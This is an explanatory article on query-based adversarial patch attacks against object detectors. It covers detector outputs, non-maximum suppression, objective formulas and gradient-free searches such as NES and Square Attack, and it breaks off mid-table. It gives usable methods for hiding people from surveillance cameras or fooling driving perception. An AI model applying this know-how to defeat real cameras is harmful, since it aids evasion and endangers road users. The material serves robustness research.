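# Query-based adversarial patch attacks on object detectors using returned boxes and scores

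## What does an object detector return, and what can an outsider observe?

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "person" or "dog" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An adversarial patch is a printed or pasted pattern that makes a detector miss or mislabel what the camera shows. In a query-based attack, the attacker cannot see inside the detector. They send it an image containing a trial patch, read the returned boxes and scores, change the patch and try again. Each image sent and response read is one query. Only these responses guide the search, and they contain a very small part of what the detector has computed.

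### How detectors reach their boxes

Detectors come in three main designs. One-stage detectors go from image to boxes in a single pass. The best-known family is YOLO ("You Only Look Once"). In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), who develop a current version, call YOLO the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. An older version, *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018), lays three grids of different fineness over the image and predicts three boxes for every grid cell. Each box starts from a preset shape, called an anchor, which the network shifts and stretches by four numbers. The network also predicts a fifth number, the objectness, which is its estimate of whether the box contains any object. Finally, it gives each box 80 class scores, one for each kind of object in COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

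For an image of 416 by 416 pixels the grids measure 13, 26 and 52 cells a side, so the number of candidate boxes is

(13² + 26² + 52²) × 3 = 10,647.

With 85 numbers per candidate, the raw output contains about 905,000 numbers. Limberg, Harter and colleagues (2022) argue in *YOLO -- You only look 10647 times* that such a model is best understood as classifying 10,647 fixed regions in parallel. They worked with the later YOLOv4, which has identical grids. The count grows with the size of the image. YOLOv3 produces 120,960 boxes at 1024 by 1920 pixels, according to *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019).

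Two-stage detectors first propose regions that might contain an object, then classify them. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard example. A small region proposal network slides over a grid of image features and gives an objectness score to each of nine anchors at every position, in three sizes and three shapes. A typical image of 1000 by 600 pixels has roughly 20,000 anchors. Removing near-duplicates leaves about 2,000 regions, and at test time the network passes on the 300 with the highest scores. The second stage assigns a class to each of these regions and adjusts its box. An outsider sees the second stage's scores, but not the objectness scores that determined which regions reached it.

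The third design uses no anchors. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which is built on the transformer, a network whose parts exchange information through a mechanism called attention. DETR has 100 prediction slots, and each slot outputs either one box with a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one slot, so a second slot that reports the same object counts as an error. The slots learn to avoid duplicates by attending to one another. Researchers call the slots "object queries", but they are unrelated to the queries an attacker sends. Early models of this type were slow. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) presents one that runs in real time and lets the operator lower the maximum number of detections by dropping slots after training.

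### From thousands of candidates to three boxes

A one-stage detector reduces 10,647 candidates to a usable list in two steps, each with a threshold that the operator chooses. The first deletes every candidate whose score falls below the confidence threshold. The second, non-maximum suppression (NMS), deals with duplicates, since several neighbouring candidates usually respond to the same object. Limberg and colleagues found that at most four grid cells, and most often one or two, respond strongly to any one object.

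NMS usually measures the overlap between two boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With an offset of 50 pixels, it drops to 0.33. As described in *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023), NMS moves the highest-scoring candidate to the final list, deletes every remaining candidate whose IoU with it exceeds a set value, and repeats until no candidates are left.

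Suppose a street photograph shows a person, a bicycle and a dog, and the operator has set both thresholds to 0.5. The figures are invented, but typical in kind. Of the 10,647 candidates, 10,641 score too low and disappear at once. Six remain:

| Candidate | Confidence score | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.92 | returned |
| Bicycle A | 0.88 | returned |
| Person B | 0.85 | deleted, IoU 0.81 with person A |
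| Dog | 0.77 | returned |
| Bicycle B | 0.70 | deleted, IoU 0.74 with bicycle A |
| Person C | 0.61 | deleted, IoU 0.66 with person A |

The outsider receives three boxes, each with four coordinates, a label and a score. That is 18 values instead of about 905,000. In many YOLO models the score is the objectness multiplied by the class probability, so the 0.92 might be 0.95 × 0.97, and the outsider cannot tell which factor a patch has changed. Implementations also differ in which number they compare with the threshold. Terven and Cordova-Esparza filter on the confidence score, whereas *Daedalus* (2019), an attack on NMS, describes YOLOv3 as discarding boxes on objectness alone.

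Non-maximum suppression (NMS) and the confidence threshold both hide information that matters to an attacker. Suppose a detector produces two overlapping candidate boxes for the same person, A scoring 0.92 and B scoring 0.85, and a patch lowers A to 0.80 without affecting B. NMS now keeps B and deletes A, so the attacker sees the score drop by 0.07 rather than 0.12, and the returned box moves slightly. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) names this as one of the two main difficulties of attacking a detector through queries, since suppressing one box may cause another to appear in nearly the same place. The threshold hides differences between low scores. If it is set at 0.5, a person whose best candidate scores 0.49 is missing from the output, as is one whose best candidate scores 0.01, although the first may reappear when the light changes.

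DETR-type models have a score threshold but are designed to produce no duplicate boxes for NMS to hide. Carion and colleagues checked this by applying NMS to DETR's output. It improved accuracy after the first layer of the decoder, the part that fills the slots, where duplicates are still common, but slightly lowered accuracy after the last layers because it deleted correct boxes. With the threshold near zero, an outsider could in principle read all 100 slots. The YOLO line is also moving away from NMS. Jocher and colleagues give YOLO26 an output path without NMS and an optional conventional one, though they note that most detectors built on convolutional networks, the older and still common type, rely on NMS.

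### How average precision measures a detector, and an attack

Studies of patches mostly report their effect as a fall in average precision (AP), so it helps to compute one by hand. The recipe follows *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016). Let the test images contain four people, and let the detector return five "person" boxes, with scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. The first, second and fourth each overlap a different real person with an IoU above 0.5 and count as correct. The other two are false alarms. Going down the list from the top, one notes after each box the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real people found so far):

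| Boxes counted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, with each dip in precision raised to the best precision at any higher recall. Here precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then zero, because the detector misses the fourth person. The area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. If a patch hides the person detected by the second box, the same calculation on the remaining four boxes gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.42. mAP is the mean of AP over all classes, and papers usually report both as percentages.

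The older benchmark, PASCAL VOC, counts a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5. COCO averages the average precision over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is much stricter. Redmon and Farhadi's YOLOv3 scores 57.9 by the first standard and 33.0 by the second on the same COCO images, so a drop "to 30" is hard to interpret without knowing which standard was used. Robinson and colleagues' largest model now exceeds 60 by the stricter standard.

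AP is also an imperfect measure of whether a patch has hidden a person. Redmon and Farhadi object that it depends only on how boxes rank within each class. If a patch halved all five scores in the example, AP would stay at 0.69, but an operator using a threshold of 0.5 would see no people. Evaluations avoid the effect of the threshold by setting it very low; Robinson and colleagues use 0.01. Conversely, a patch that creates confident false boxes lowers AP even if the detector still finds every real person. A reported fall in AP therefore shows that the patch disturbed the detector, but does not show how.

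### Patches and their goals

Most early attacks on image models changed every pixel of an image x by at most a small ε, so that the altered image x′ looked the same to a person. This works on a digital file but is hard to do in a physical scene, where the attacker would have to control everything the camera records. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) confined the change to one region and let the pixels there change by any amount. They trained the patch over many photographs and over random positions, sizes and rotations. When they laid a printed sticker of the patch on a table beside a banana, a classifier that had reported a banana with 97% confidence reported a toaster with 99% confidence.

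That sticker did not carry over to detectors. Brown and colleagues had predicted that a detector would find a toaster where the patch lay and be otherwise unaffected. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, pasted the toaster patch into a scene, and Faster R-CNN still found the other objects. They then used the detector's own gradients to train a patch of 40 by 40 pixels. Placed in a corner of the image, this patch cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.1 to 2.9 according to their table (their text gives 0). A year later Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, also used gradients to make a patch about 40 centimetres square that a person can hold, and showed on video that it often hid the person holding it from YOLOv2.

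A hiding attack tries to remove the target object from the detector's output, while a misclassification attack tries to leave a box around the object with the wrong label. Thys and colleagues compared patches that lowered the objectness score with patches that lowered only the score for "person". With the second kind, the detector tended to label the person as something else. On test images with the patch pasted in, the share of people still detected fell to 26% with the objectness patch but only to 78% with the class-score patch, compared with 87% for a square of random noise. The share without a patch was 100% by construction, because they took the detector's own output on clean images as the truth.

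Some success measures do not distinguish between making an object disappear and changing its label. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful when the highest score for the image's original top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or less. A boat that disappears meets this test, and so does one of the paper's examples, in which a boat scored at 0.91 becomes a cat scored at 0.92. Either outcome would help a burglar avoid a camera that sounds an alarm on "person", but for a car that must brake for any obstacle, a wrong label may be harmless while a missing box is harmful.

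Patches also differ in how widely they have to work. A universal patch should succeed on images that were not used to make it. Brown and colleagues wanted this kind, so that one person could make a patch and others could print it. An image-specific patch, like those of MohajerAnsari and colleagues, has to defeat the detector on only one image, and each new image needs a new search. Attacking a single image is much easier, so success rates for the two kinds are not directly comparable. A patch made for one scene falls between the two. Thys and colleagues point out that an attacker with footage from a particular camera could train on it, and they presume the resulting patch would beat a general-purpose one.

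### How much the attacker can see

The remaining variable is access, and four levels cover most of the literature. The last column applies them to the street photograph.

| Level of access | What the attacker can read | For the street photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | the whole model, including how each pixel affects each score | everything |
| Raw candidates | all boxes before thresholding and NMS | 10,647 boxes |
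| Final boxes with top scores | position, label and confidence score of each returned box | 3 boxes, 18 values |
| Boxes and labels only | the same without scores | 3 boxes, 15 values |

The first level is "white-box" access, which Liu and colleagues and Thys and colleagues both had. The attacker can use gradients to find the direction in which to change every pixel of the patch at once, without guessing. At the second level, the attacker has no gradients but can still see person B, person C and the candidate at 0.49. This access is realistic mainly for someone who runs a copy of the detector and can read its output before the final steps.

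The rest of this account concerns attacks at the third level, score-based black-box access. MohajerAnsari and colleagues define this formally as a setting where the detector returns a set of triples (b, c, s) for each image, meaning box, class and confidence score, and the attacker has no access to gradients or parameters. This gives the attacker less information than score-based access to a classifier, which often includes a score for every class. Liang and colleagues study an attacker who sees only the boxes that survive NMS and the top score of each. They place this setting between score-based attacks and the fourth level, where the attacker sees only decisions.

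Authors also use "black-box" for attacks that send no queries. Liu and colleagues call DPatch a black-box attack, although they trained it by back-propagation, because a patch made on one detector also disrupts another. In such a transfer attack, the attacker has full access to a substitute model and hopes the patch also works on the target. A query-based search needs no substitute and can use the target detector's responses to improve the patch.

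Even within the third level, the operator's settings affect how much the detector returns. If the confidence threshold were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the attacker could track the person's score until it fell below 0.01. The attacker still couldn't see the duplicate boxes that NMS deletes.

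## How are boxes and scores turned into one number to minimise?

A search without gradients compares trial patches and keeps or moves towards the better ones. To compare them, it needs a single number per trial, called the objective, but the detector returns a list of boxes whose length can change with every query. The attacker therefore has to choose a formula that turns the list into one number. The choice matters because the search lowers that number in whatever way is easiest, and some ways leave the person as easy to detect as before.

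In the formulas below, each returned detection j has a box bⱼ, a class cⱼ and a confidence score sⱼ. The target has class t and true box g. An attacker without hand-drawn labels can take g from the detector's output on the unpatched image.

### The highest remaining score

The simplest objective uses a single box. MohajerAnsari and colleagues, whose PatchBandit attack searches for a patch's position and size as well as its pattern, take the highest score that the detector still gives to the target class:

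highest score = max sⱼ over all boxes with cⱼ = t, or 0 if there are none.

Before the search starts, these attacks set t to the class with the highest score in the unpatched image. The reward for each trial patch is how far it lowers that score. If a boat scores 0.91 without a patch and the highest-scoring "boat" box left with the patch scores 0.64, the reward is 0.27.

The formula does not contain g, so an attacker can compute it without knowing where the object is, but this also means that it does not distinguish one boat from another. If the image shows two boats, scoring 0.91 and 0.88, hiding the first completely lowers the objective by only 0.03, and lowering the second's score has no effect while the first still scores higher. A false "boat" box on an empty pier would count as much as a real one. The objective can also reach zero either because the detector misses the boat or because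 it labels the boat as something else.

### The sum of the scores

Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, present an attack called BBNP, which uses an image-generating network to make patches that look natural. Its detection term adds up all the person detections:

sum = Σ (objectnessⱼ × class probabilityⱼ) over all person detections.

They average this over the training images. In YOLO models whose confidence score is this same product, the formula is the sum of the returned scores. Every box now contributes, so lowering a second person's score immediately lowers the sum. But the sum also depends on the number of boxes, and it can rise when two weaker boxes replace one strong one. Lapid and colleagues optimised on images of one person each, where any second person box must be a duplicate or a false alarm.

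Their full objective has two further terms. One, with a weight of 0.1, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The other, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, favours patches that resemble something an image classifier recognises. A smoother patch can therefore lower the total without hiding people any better.

The attack can also minimise the average score, but averaging over only the remaining boxes can make the result look worse when an object is hidden. If two objects score 0.9 and 0.5, their average is 0.7. Hiding the weaker one completely raises the average to 0.9. *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models* (McIntyre-Garcia, Heymans and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by always dividing by the number of objects in the original image, which gives 0.45. Its attack, TM-EVO, spreads noise over the objects instead of pasting a patch, and its objective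 adds penalties for the share of pixels changed and the distance from the original image. It stops once no object scores above 0.9, which is a lenient test because an operator using a threshold of 0.5 would still see an object at 0.89.

### Counting only boxes that overlap the target

Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ColorFD*, hide aircraft in overhead images with small squares of plain colour. Their images contain about four aircraft each, so the objective has to keep track of several targets. For each target k, with class tₖ and true box gₖ, they compute

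fₖ = max sⱼ over boxes with cⱼ = tₖ and IoU(bⱼ, gₖ) ≥ τ, or 0 if there are none,

and then add up the fₖ. The condition on IoU works as a gate. A false "aircraft" box on the runway no longer counts, and hiding one aircraft earns full credit whatever happens to the others. The formula also matches their definition of success, which is that no box of the right class overlaps the target with an IoU of τ or more. They set τ to 0.3, and the detector's confidence threshold is also 0.3, so each aircraft contributes either zero or at least 0.3.

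A box just below the IoU threshold, such as one with a score of 0.95 and an IoU of 0.29, adds nothing to the objective, even though the output clearly shows that the detector found the aircraft. The attacker also needs to know gₖ, which is easy for a parked aircraft and harder for a person walking through the scene.

Multiplying a box's score by its IoU avoids the sharp cut-off. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply each candidate box's score by its IoU with the largest person in the image, then minimise the highest product. They train patches with gradients on a substitute model, but an attacker who sees only the final boxes and scores can compute the same quantity. An earlier loss added the highest objectness to the highest IoU, and Cao and colleagues point out that these could come from different boxes. Their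 product avoids this weakness because both factors come from the same box.

### Three patches and five rankings

An invented example shows how far these formulas can disagree. Suppose the detector returns boxes that score at least 0.3, and NMS deletes any box whose IoU with a stronger one exceeds 0.5. Three trial patches leave a person with these boxes:

- Patch A leaves one box at 0.60, which fits the person well, with an IoU of 0.8.
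- Patch B leaves two boxes at 0.45 and 0.40, shifted left and right by a quarter of the person's width. Each has an IoU of 0.6 with the true box but only 0.33 with the other, so NMS keeps both.
- Patch C leaves one box at 0.90 that covers only the upper 40% of the person, with an IoU of 0.4.

| Objective | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.90 | B |
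| Sum of scores | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 | A |
| Highest score with IoU of at least 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 | C |
| Highest score with IoU of at least 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.90 | B |
| Highest product of score and IoU | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.36 | B |

For a camera that sounds an alarm at any "person" box, patch C is the worst of the three, since the detector reports a person with 90% confidence. Yet the gate at 0.5 gives C a zero, the best possible value. Average precision at the usual IoU of 0.5 would also count this person as missed. The lower gate that Guo and colleagues use would count the box. The sum puts A ahead of B only because the scores of B's two weak boxes add up to more than the score of A's single box.

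The ranking also depends on the confidence threshold, which the attacker does not control. If the operator raises it to 0.5, both of B's boxes disappear and B's value drops to zero in every row. The sum then favours B, and the gate at 0.5 no longer separates B from C.

An attack can also keep several objectives separate instead of combining them into one number. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) describes a test method that finds, for each real object, the box of the same class with the highest IoU, and treats that box's score and IoU as separate objectives. A third objective keeps the disturbance small. On the first two objectives, patch B beats A because both its score and its overlap are lower. Neither B nor C beats the other, because B has the lower score and C has the lower overlap. The search then returns a set of compromises, and someone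 still has to choose among them.

### The replacement box

All these formulas use the boxes that survive NMS, so a suppressed neighbour can replace a box that the patch has weakened. In the street photograph, a patch that cut person A's score from 0.92 to 0.30 would lower the highest score by only 0.07, because NMS would then keep person B at 0.85. To hide the person, the patch must push all three candidates below the threshold, but the attacker cannot see how many there are or what they score.

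Two-stage detectors also have this problem among their region proposals. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) notes that if an attack disturbs only some of the top-scoring proposals, others can replace them at the next step and the final detection may still be correct. The paper's solution is to attack the proposals densely, which requires access to the model's internals. An attacker limited to queries has to find a pattern that disturbs all the nearby proposals at once.

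Liang and colleagues designed their attack, PRFA, with this in mind. It makes small changes to the pixels of whole rectangles, so as to disturb every candidate inside them. Their stated goal is that each returned box should either have the wrong class or overlap every real object with an IoU below 0.5. The objective switches between these two routes according to the score. For each pair of a returned box j and a real object k of the same class, it adds

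- IoU(bⱼ, gₖ), if sⱼ is at least 0.90;
- λ × (sⱼ − rⱼ), if sⱼ is below 0.90.

Here rⱼ is the highest score that the same box gets for any other class, and λ balances the two parts. The aim is to shift a box when the detector gives it high confidence, and to attack its label when the confidence is lower.

As written, the formula has several weaknesses. Lowering a box's score has no effect while the score stays above 0.90, as in a fall from 0.99 to 0.91. Below 0.90, the box's position does not matter, so a weak false box at the edge of the image counts as much as one on the target. Such a box is also counted once for every real object of its class, so a false "person" box in a picture of five people counts five times. The margin also requires rⱼ, which an attacker who sees only each box's top score, as in the paper's own setting, would have to leave out or guess.

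A follow-up by an overlapping team deals with the replacement box in the objective itself. Liang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, present an attack called GARSDC that tries to reduce true detections and increase false ones at the same time. A detection is true if it has the right class and an IoU above 0.5 with a real object. With the equal weights they use, the quantity to minimise is

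½ Σ (sⱼ − rⱼ) over true detections − ½ Σ (sⱼ − rⱼ) over false detections.

The first part of the loss falls as the gap between the correct labels' scores and the runner-up scores shrinks. The second part falls when the labels on false detections score well above the alternatives. Liang and colleagues argue that false boxes prevent new true ones from appearing.

NMS can delete a correct box when a misplaced box nearby scores higher. If a person is 100 pixels wide and a false box of the same size is shifted sideways by 40 pixels, its IoU with the true box is 0.43, too low to count as correct. A candidate shifted by 20 pixels in the same direction would count, with an IoU of 0.67. But it also has an IoU of 0.67 with the false box, so NMS deletes it if the false box scores higher. The evaluation then records one missed person and one false alarm, although the remaining box still covers 60% of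 the person.

This objective can also reward an attack that hides nothing. A person detected at 0.90, with a runner-up class at 0.05, contributes 0.425. Two false boxes elsewhere, each with a margin of 0.5, together subtract 0.5 and bring the total to −0.075. That is lower than the zero an attacker would get by hiding the person and creating no false boxes.

Both formulas favour patch C in the example above. With λ set to 1 and every runner-up score at 0.05, PRFA's objective gives 0.55 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.40 for C. GARSDC's objective gives about 0.28 for A and −0.43 for C, because C's badly placed box counts as a false detection.

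### Flat regions and jumps

An objective can guide a search only where small changes to the patch alter its value. Once the person's best candidate falls below the confidence threshold, the highest score is zero no matter how far below it the candidate lies, so the search has no guidance for lowering it further. This hardly matters for an attack on one digital image, which has already succeeded by then, but a patch meant for printing needs a safety margin. Averaging over several views restores some guidance. If a patch hides the person in seven views out of ten, the attacker can still use the scores from the other three to tell whether the next version is better, though each trial then takes ten queries.

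For false detections, the flat region of the objective comes at the start of the search. With a score threshold of 0.5, raising a false box's score from 0.10 to 0.40 doesn't change the second part of GARSDC's objective, because the box counts only once its score passes the threshold.

If the best value has not improved for ten rounds, TM-EVO, by McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues, raises the weight of the confidence term by 5% and lowers the weights of the two noise penalties by 5%. This lets the search accept noisier images. The change cannot help where the confidence term is flat, because the larger weight then multiplies a difference of zero.

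The objective can also change too abruptly. If the only candidate above a threshold of 0.5 slips from 0.51 to 0.49, the highest returned score falls from 0.51 to zero, even though the candidate's score inside the detector changed by only 0.02. With a threshold of 0.01, the drop to zero would be about 0.01.

NMS also causes jumps, in some formulas more than others. It does not make the highest score jump, because it never deletes the strongest box of a class. When a neighbour becomes the strongest box, the objective stops falling but does not jump. The sum of the scores can jump, however. For example, the candidates at 0.92 and 0.85 might have an IoU of 0.51 when the NMS threshold is 0.5. If a patch moves them apart until their IoU is 0.49, the detector returns both, and the sum rises from 0.92 to 1.77 although neither score has changed. *Daedalus* exploits this weakness by using gradients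 to raise the scores of many boxes and shrink their overlaps, so that NMS leaves most of the redundant boxes in the output.

The gated objective can jump as well. Suppose that, of the two shifted boxes in the previous example, the badly placed one scores 0.80 and the well-placed one 0.79. NMS keeps the badly placed box, which fails a gate at 0.5, so the objective is zero. If the scores are swapped, NMS keeps the well-placed box and the objective becomes 0.80. A search that estimates slopes from small differences between trials will get a hugely inflated estimate at such a jump. Detectors without NMS, such as DETR, do not produce these jumps, though they still have the one at the confidence threshold.

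### Experiments that compare objectives

Liang and colleagues made the cleanest comparison under query access. They kept PRFA's search and replaced only its objective with GARSDC's, allowing up to 4,000 queries per image on COCO photographs.

| Detector | mAP without attack | PRFA's own objective | With the false-detection term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFL | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| YOLOX | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

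The number of queries barely changed, with the average on GFL going from 3,571 to 3,604. Most of the gain on GFL came from medium-sized objects, while the figure for large ones stayed at 0.45. mAP did fall, but confident false boxes also lower mAP, and the new term rewards such boxes. The comparison therefore does not show that the detector missed more objects.

Lapid and colleagues got worse patches by minimising objectness alone than by minimising the product of objectness and class probability. They show this in plots but do not state the size of the difference in the text. They attribute it to the product better reflecting the detector's overall confidence in a person. Thys and colleagues, by contrast, got their best gradient-trained patches by minimising the highest objectness score. The two experiments differ in detector, search method and whether they used the highest value or a sum,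 so they do not establish which factor matters more. The question matters little in practice to an attacker who sees only the product.

The best evidence on the role of overlap comes from gradient-based work. Cao and colleagues first tried to lower IoU alone and failed to hide a person in any image. The IoU fell to about 0.6, but the score stayed high enough for detection. Lowering only the scores works better, but candidates with a poor fit and a moderate score can then appear after NMS, a side effect related to the replacement box. In a comparison of four losses with YOLOv3 as the substitute model, the product of objectness, class probability and IoU did best on all their measures. They computed these losses on the raw candidates, before NMS, where the jumps described above do not occur. They did not test whether the product still does best when an attacker can compute it only from returned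 boxes.

Cao and colleagues also measured how poorly mAP can reflect whether a patch hides people. They count an image as a success only if at least one person in it has no overlapping box. On Faster R-CNN, they compared patches from two earlier attacks, T-SEA and NAP. T-SEA lowers objectness, while NAP lowers the product of objectness and class probability and is designed to produce natural-looking patches.

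| Patch, tested on Faster R-CNN | mAP | Images with a fully undetected person |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.5 | 23.1% |
| T-SEA | 53.4 | 26.0% |
| NAP | 65.0 | 43.1% |
| Cao and colleagues | 27.0 | 47.5% |

T-SEA is clearly stronger than NAP when measured by mAP, but it is hardly better than random noise at making objects disappear completely, where NAP comes close to the best patch. The patches differ in more than their objectives, so the table does not isolate the effect of the formula. It does show that an attacker who tunes an objective until mAP falls may be producing many results like patch C.

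McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues compared TM-EVO, which includes penalty terms in its objective, with its predecessor EvoAttack, which uses confidence scores alone. They tested only ten images, with five runs per image and detector. Both attacks succeeded in every run, so the penalty terms did not prevent success on these images. TM-EVO changed about 61% fewer pixels on average in similar running time. Some of that reduction may come from a separate step in TM-EVO that restores altered pixels when doing so leaves the confidence term unchanged.

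None of these experiments compares the highest score, the sum and the gated score under the same search. The published differences between PatchBandit, BBNP and ColorFD therefore don't separate the effect of the objective from the effects of the rest of the attack.

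## How does a search improve a patch without gradients?

Once each trial patch has an objective value, the attacker needs a rule for choosing the next one. In gradient estimation, they use a batch of queries to estimate which direction lowers the objective, then move the whole patch that way. In random search, they make one random change and keep it if the objective falls. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) identifies these as the two common approaches. Genetic search, a relative of random search, keeps several candidates and mixes them. Researchers developed all three on image classifiers, then used them in the early attacks on detectors.

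### Estimating a slope from opposite pairs

The usual estimator is natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, applied to classifiers. Write the patch x as a list of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and let f(x) be the objective. Because f can have jumps and flat stretches, NES works with a smoothed version:

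F(x) = average of f(x + σu),

where u is a list of d random numbers from the standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the variations.

The attacker can find the slope of F without differentiating f. Call the varied patch θ = x + σu. Moving x changes how probable each θ is, but it does not change f(θ), so only the probability density p needs differentiating. The slope of p equals p times the slope of log p, and for a normal distribution the slope of log p is (θ − x)/σ², which is u/σ. Hence

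slope of F = average of f(x + σu) × u/σ.

Since u and −u are equally likely, the attacker can query in opposite pairs. With n pairs the estimate is

g = (1/n) Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] / (2σ) × uᵢ.

The pairing removes much of the noise, because the part of the objective's value that both measurements share cancels in the difference instead of multiplying the random numbers.

Suppose a toy patch x has three numbers, σ is 0.1, and u is (1, −1, 0.5). If the objective is 0.80 at x + 0.1u and 0.84 at x − 0.1u, the slope along u is (0.80 − 0.84)/0.2 = −0.2, so moving along u should lower the objective. This pair of measurements contributes −0.2 × u = (−0.2, 0.2, −0.1). A second pair, with direction (0.5, 1, −1) and objectives 0.83 and 0.81, has a slope of 0.1 and contributes (0.05, 0.1, −0.1). The two contributions average to g = (−0.075, 0.15, −0.1).

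The attacker now moves the patch in the direction opposite to g. Ilyas and colleagues use only the signs of g, so with a step of 0.01 the patch changes by (+0.01, −0.01, +0.01). They then clip the result so that no pixel differs too much from the original image. A patch has no such limit, so the attacker only needs to keep its colours between 0 and 1. The update took four queries, or forty if the objective averages over ten views.

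On a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this method produced a randomly chosen wrong label for 99.2% of 1,000 images, using a median of 11,550 queries per image.

### Why more pixels mean more noise

Each pair of queries measures the slope along one random direction u, and NES multiplies that slope by u to estimate all d entries of the gradient. Each entry of the estimate therefore contains its own slope plus random contributions from the others. Let G be the length of the true gradient. If the objective is roughly linear over the range of the variations, averaging n pairs leaves noise of about G/√n in every entry, while the true slope of a typical entry is G/√d, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about √(n/d).

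A patch of 40 by 40 pixels has 4,800 numbers, so 50 pairs give a ratio of 0.10. A patch of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 numbers, and the ratio drops to 0.014. The attacker would need 56 times as many pairs per step to get back to 0.10.

Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* that the number of random directions needed to estimate a gradient to a given relative accuracy grows in proportion to d, the number of variables. Changing one variable at a time also takes d directions, and often gives a better estimate for the same effort. They conclude that random directions have no advantage in standard optimisation.

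An attack can succeed even with a poor estimate of the gradient. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gave a one-step attack the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest. The attack changed the classifier's answer on more than 60% of images. About half of the random signs were correct by chance, so about 60% of all signs were correct. That small surplus of correct signs adds up over hundreds of thousands of values.

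The same paper proves that NES is close to the best possible estimator when nothing is known about the gradient in advance. Any large reduction in queries therefore requires prior knowledge, and the paper uses two kinds. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, so one number can represent a whole tile. Successive gradients also point in similar directions, so the last estimate is a good starting point for the next. With a limit of 10,000 queries, using both reduced the failure rate from 22.2% for NES to 4.6%. On the images where NES succeeded, the average number of queries fell from 1,735 to 703. In the 40 by 40 patch, tiles of 5 by 5 pixels would reduce 4,800 numbers to 192, and 50 pairs would then give a ratio of 0.51.

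NES over raw pixels is still in use. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) applies it to driving systems built on models that process both images and text. Each patch takes 150 steps of 20 query pairs, or about 6,000 queries. A patch of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, but each step samples only 20 directions, so a single step is almost all noise and any progress has to accumulate over many steps.

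### Random search

In random search, the attacker changes the current candidate at random, sends one query and keeps the change only if the objective falls. This doesn't require estimating the slope. The decision depends only on which of the two values is lower, not by how much, so the jumps that inflate a slope estimate do no harm. Flat regions still stop the search because changes there don't lower the objective.

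The number of queries a search needs depends mostly on what kind of change it tries, which the rule does not specify. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes one randomly placed square at a time, moving each colour channel up or down as far as the limit allows. The square covers 5% of the image at first and shrinks on a fixed schedule, so the search makes coarse changes before fine ones.

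Andriushchenko and colleagues argue for square changes because convolutional networks begin by sliding small filters over the image, and a filter can respond most strongly when the change fills its entire window. If the attacker may alter 36 pixels and the filter measures 3 by 3, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete windows, a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2 by 18 strip contains none. They tested different shapes and signs for the changes on 1,000 images, with ResNet-50, a common classifier, as the target. Every version succeeded on practically all the images, but some needed far fewer queries than others.

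| Changed pixels | Direction of the change | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | random for every pixel and channel | 401 |
| Scattered | the same within each colour channel | 339 |
| Square | random for every pixel and channel | 153 |
| Square | the same within each colour channel | 73 |

These attacks spread faint changes over the whole picture. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to visible patches, though still against classifiers. Each query tests either a new position for the patch or a new coloured square inside it, never both. They allowed the attack 10,000 queries per image and used a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, which covers less than 1% of the picture.

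| Attack on the classifier VGG | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 87.8% | 429 |
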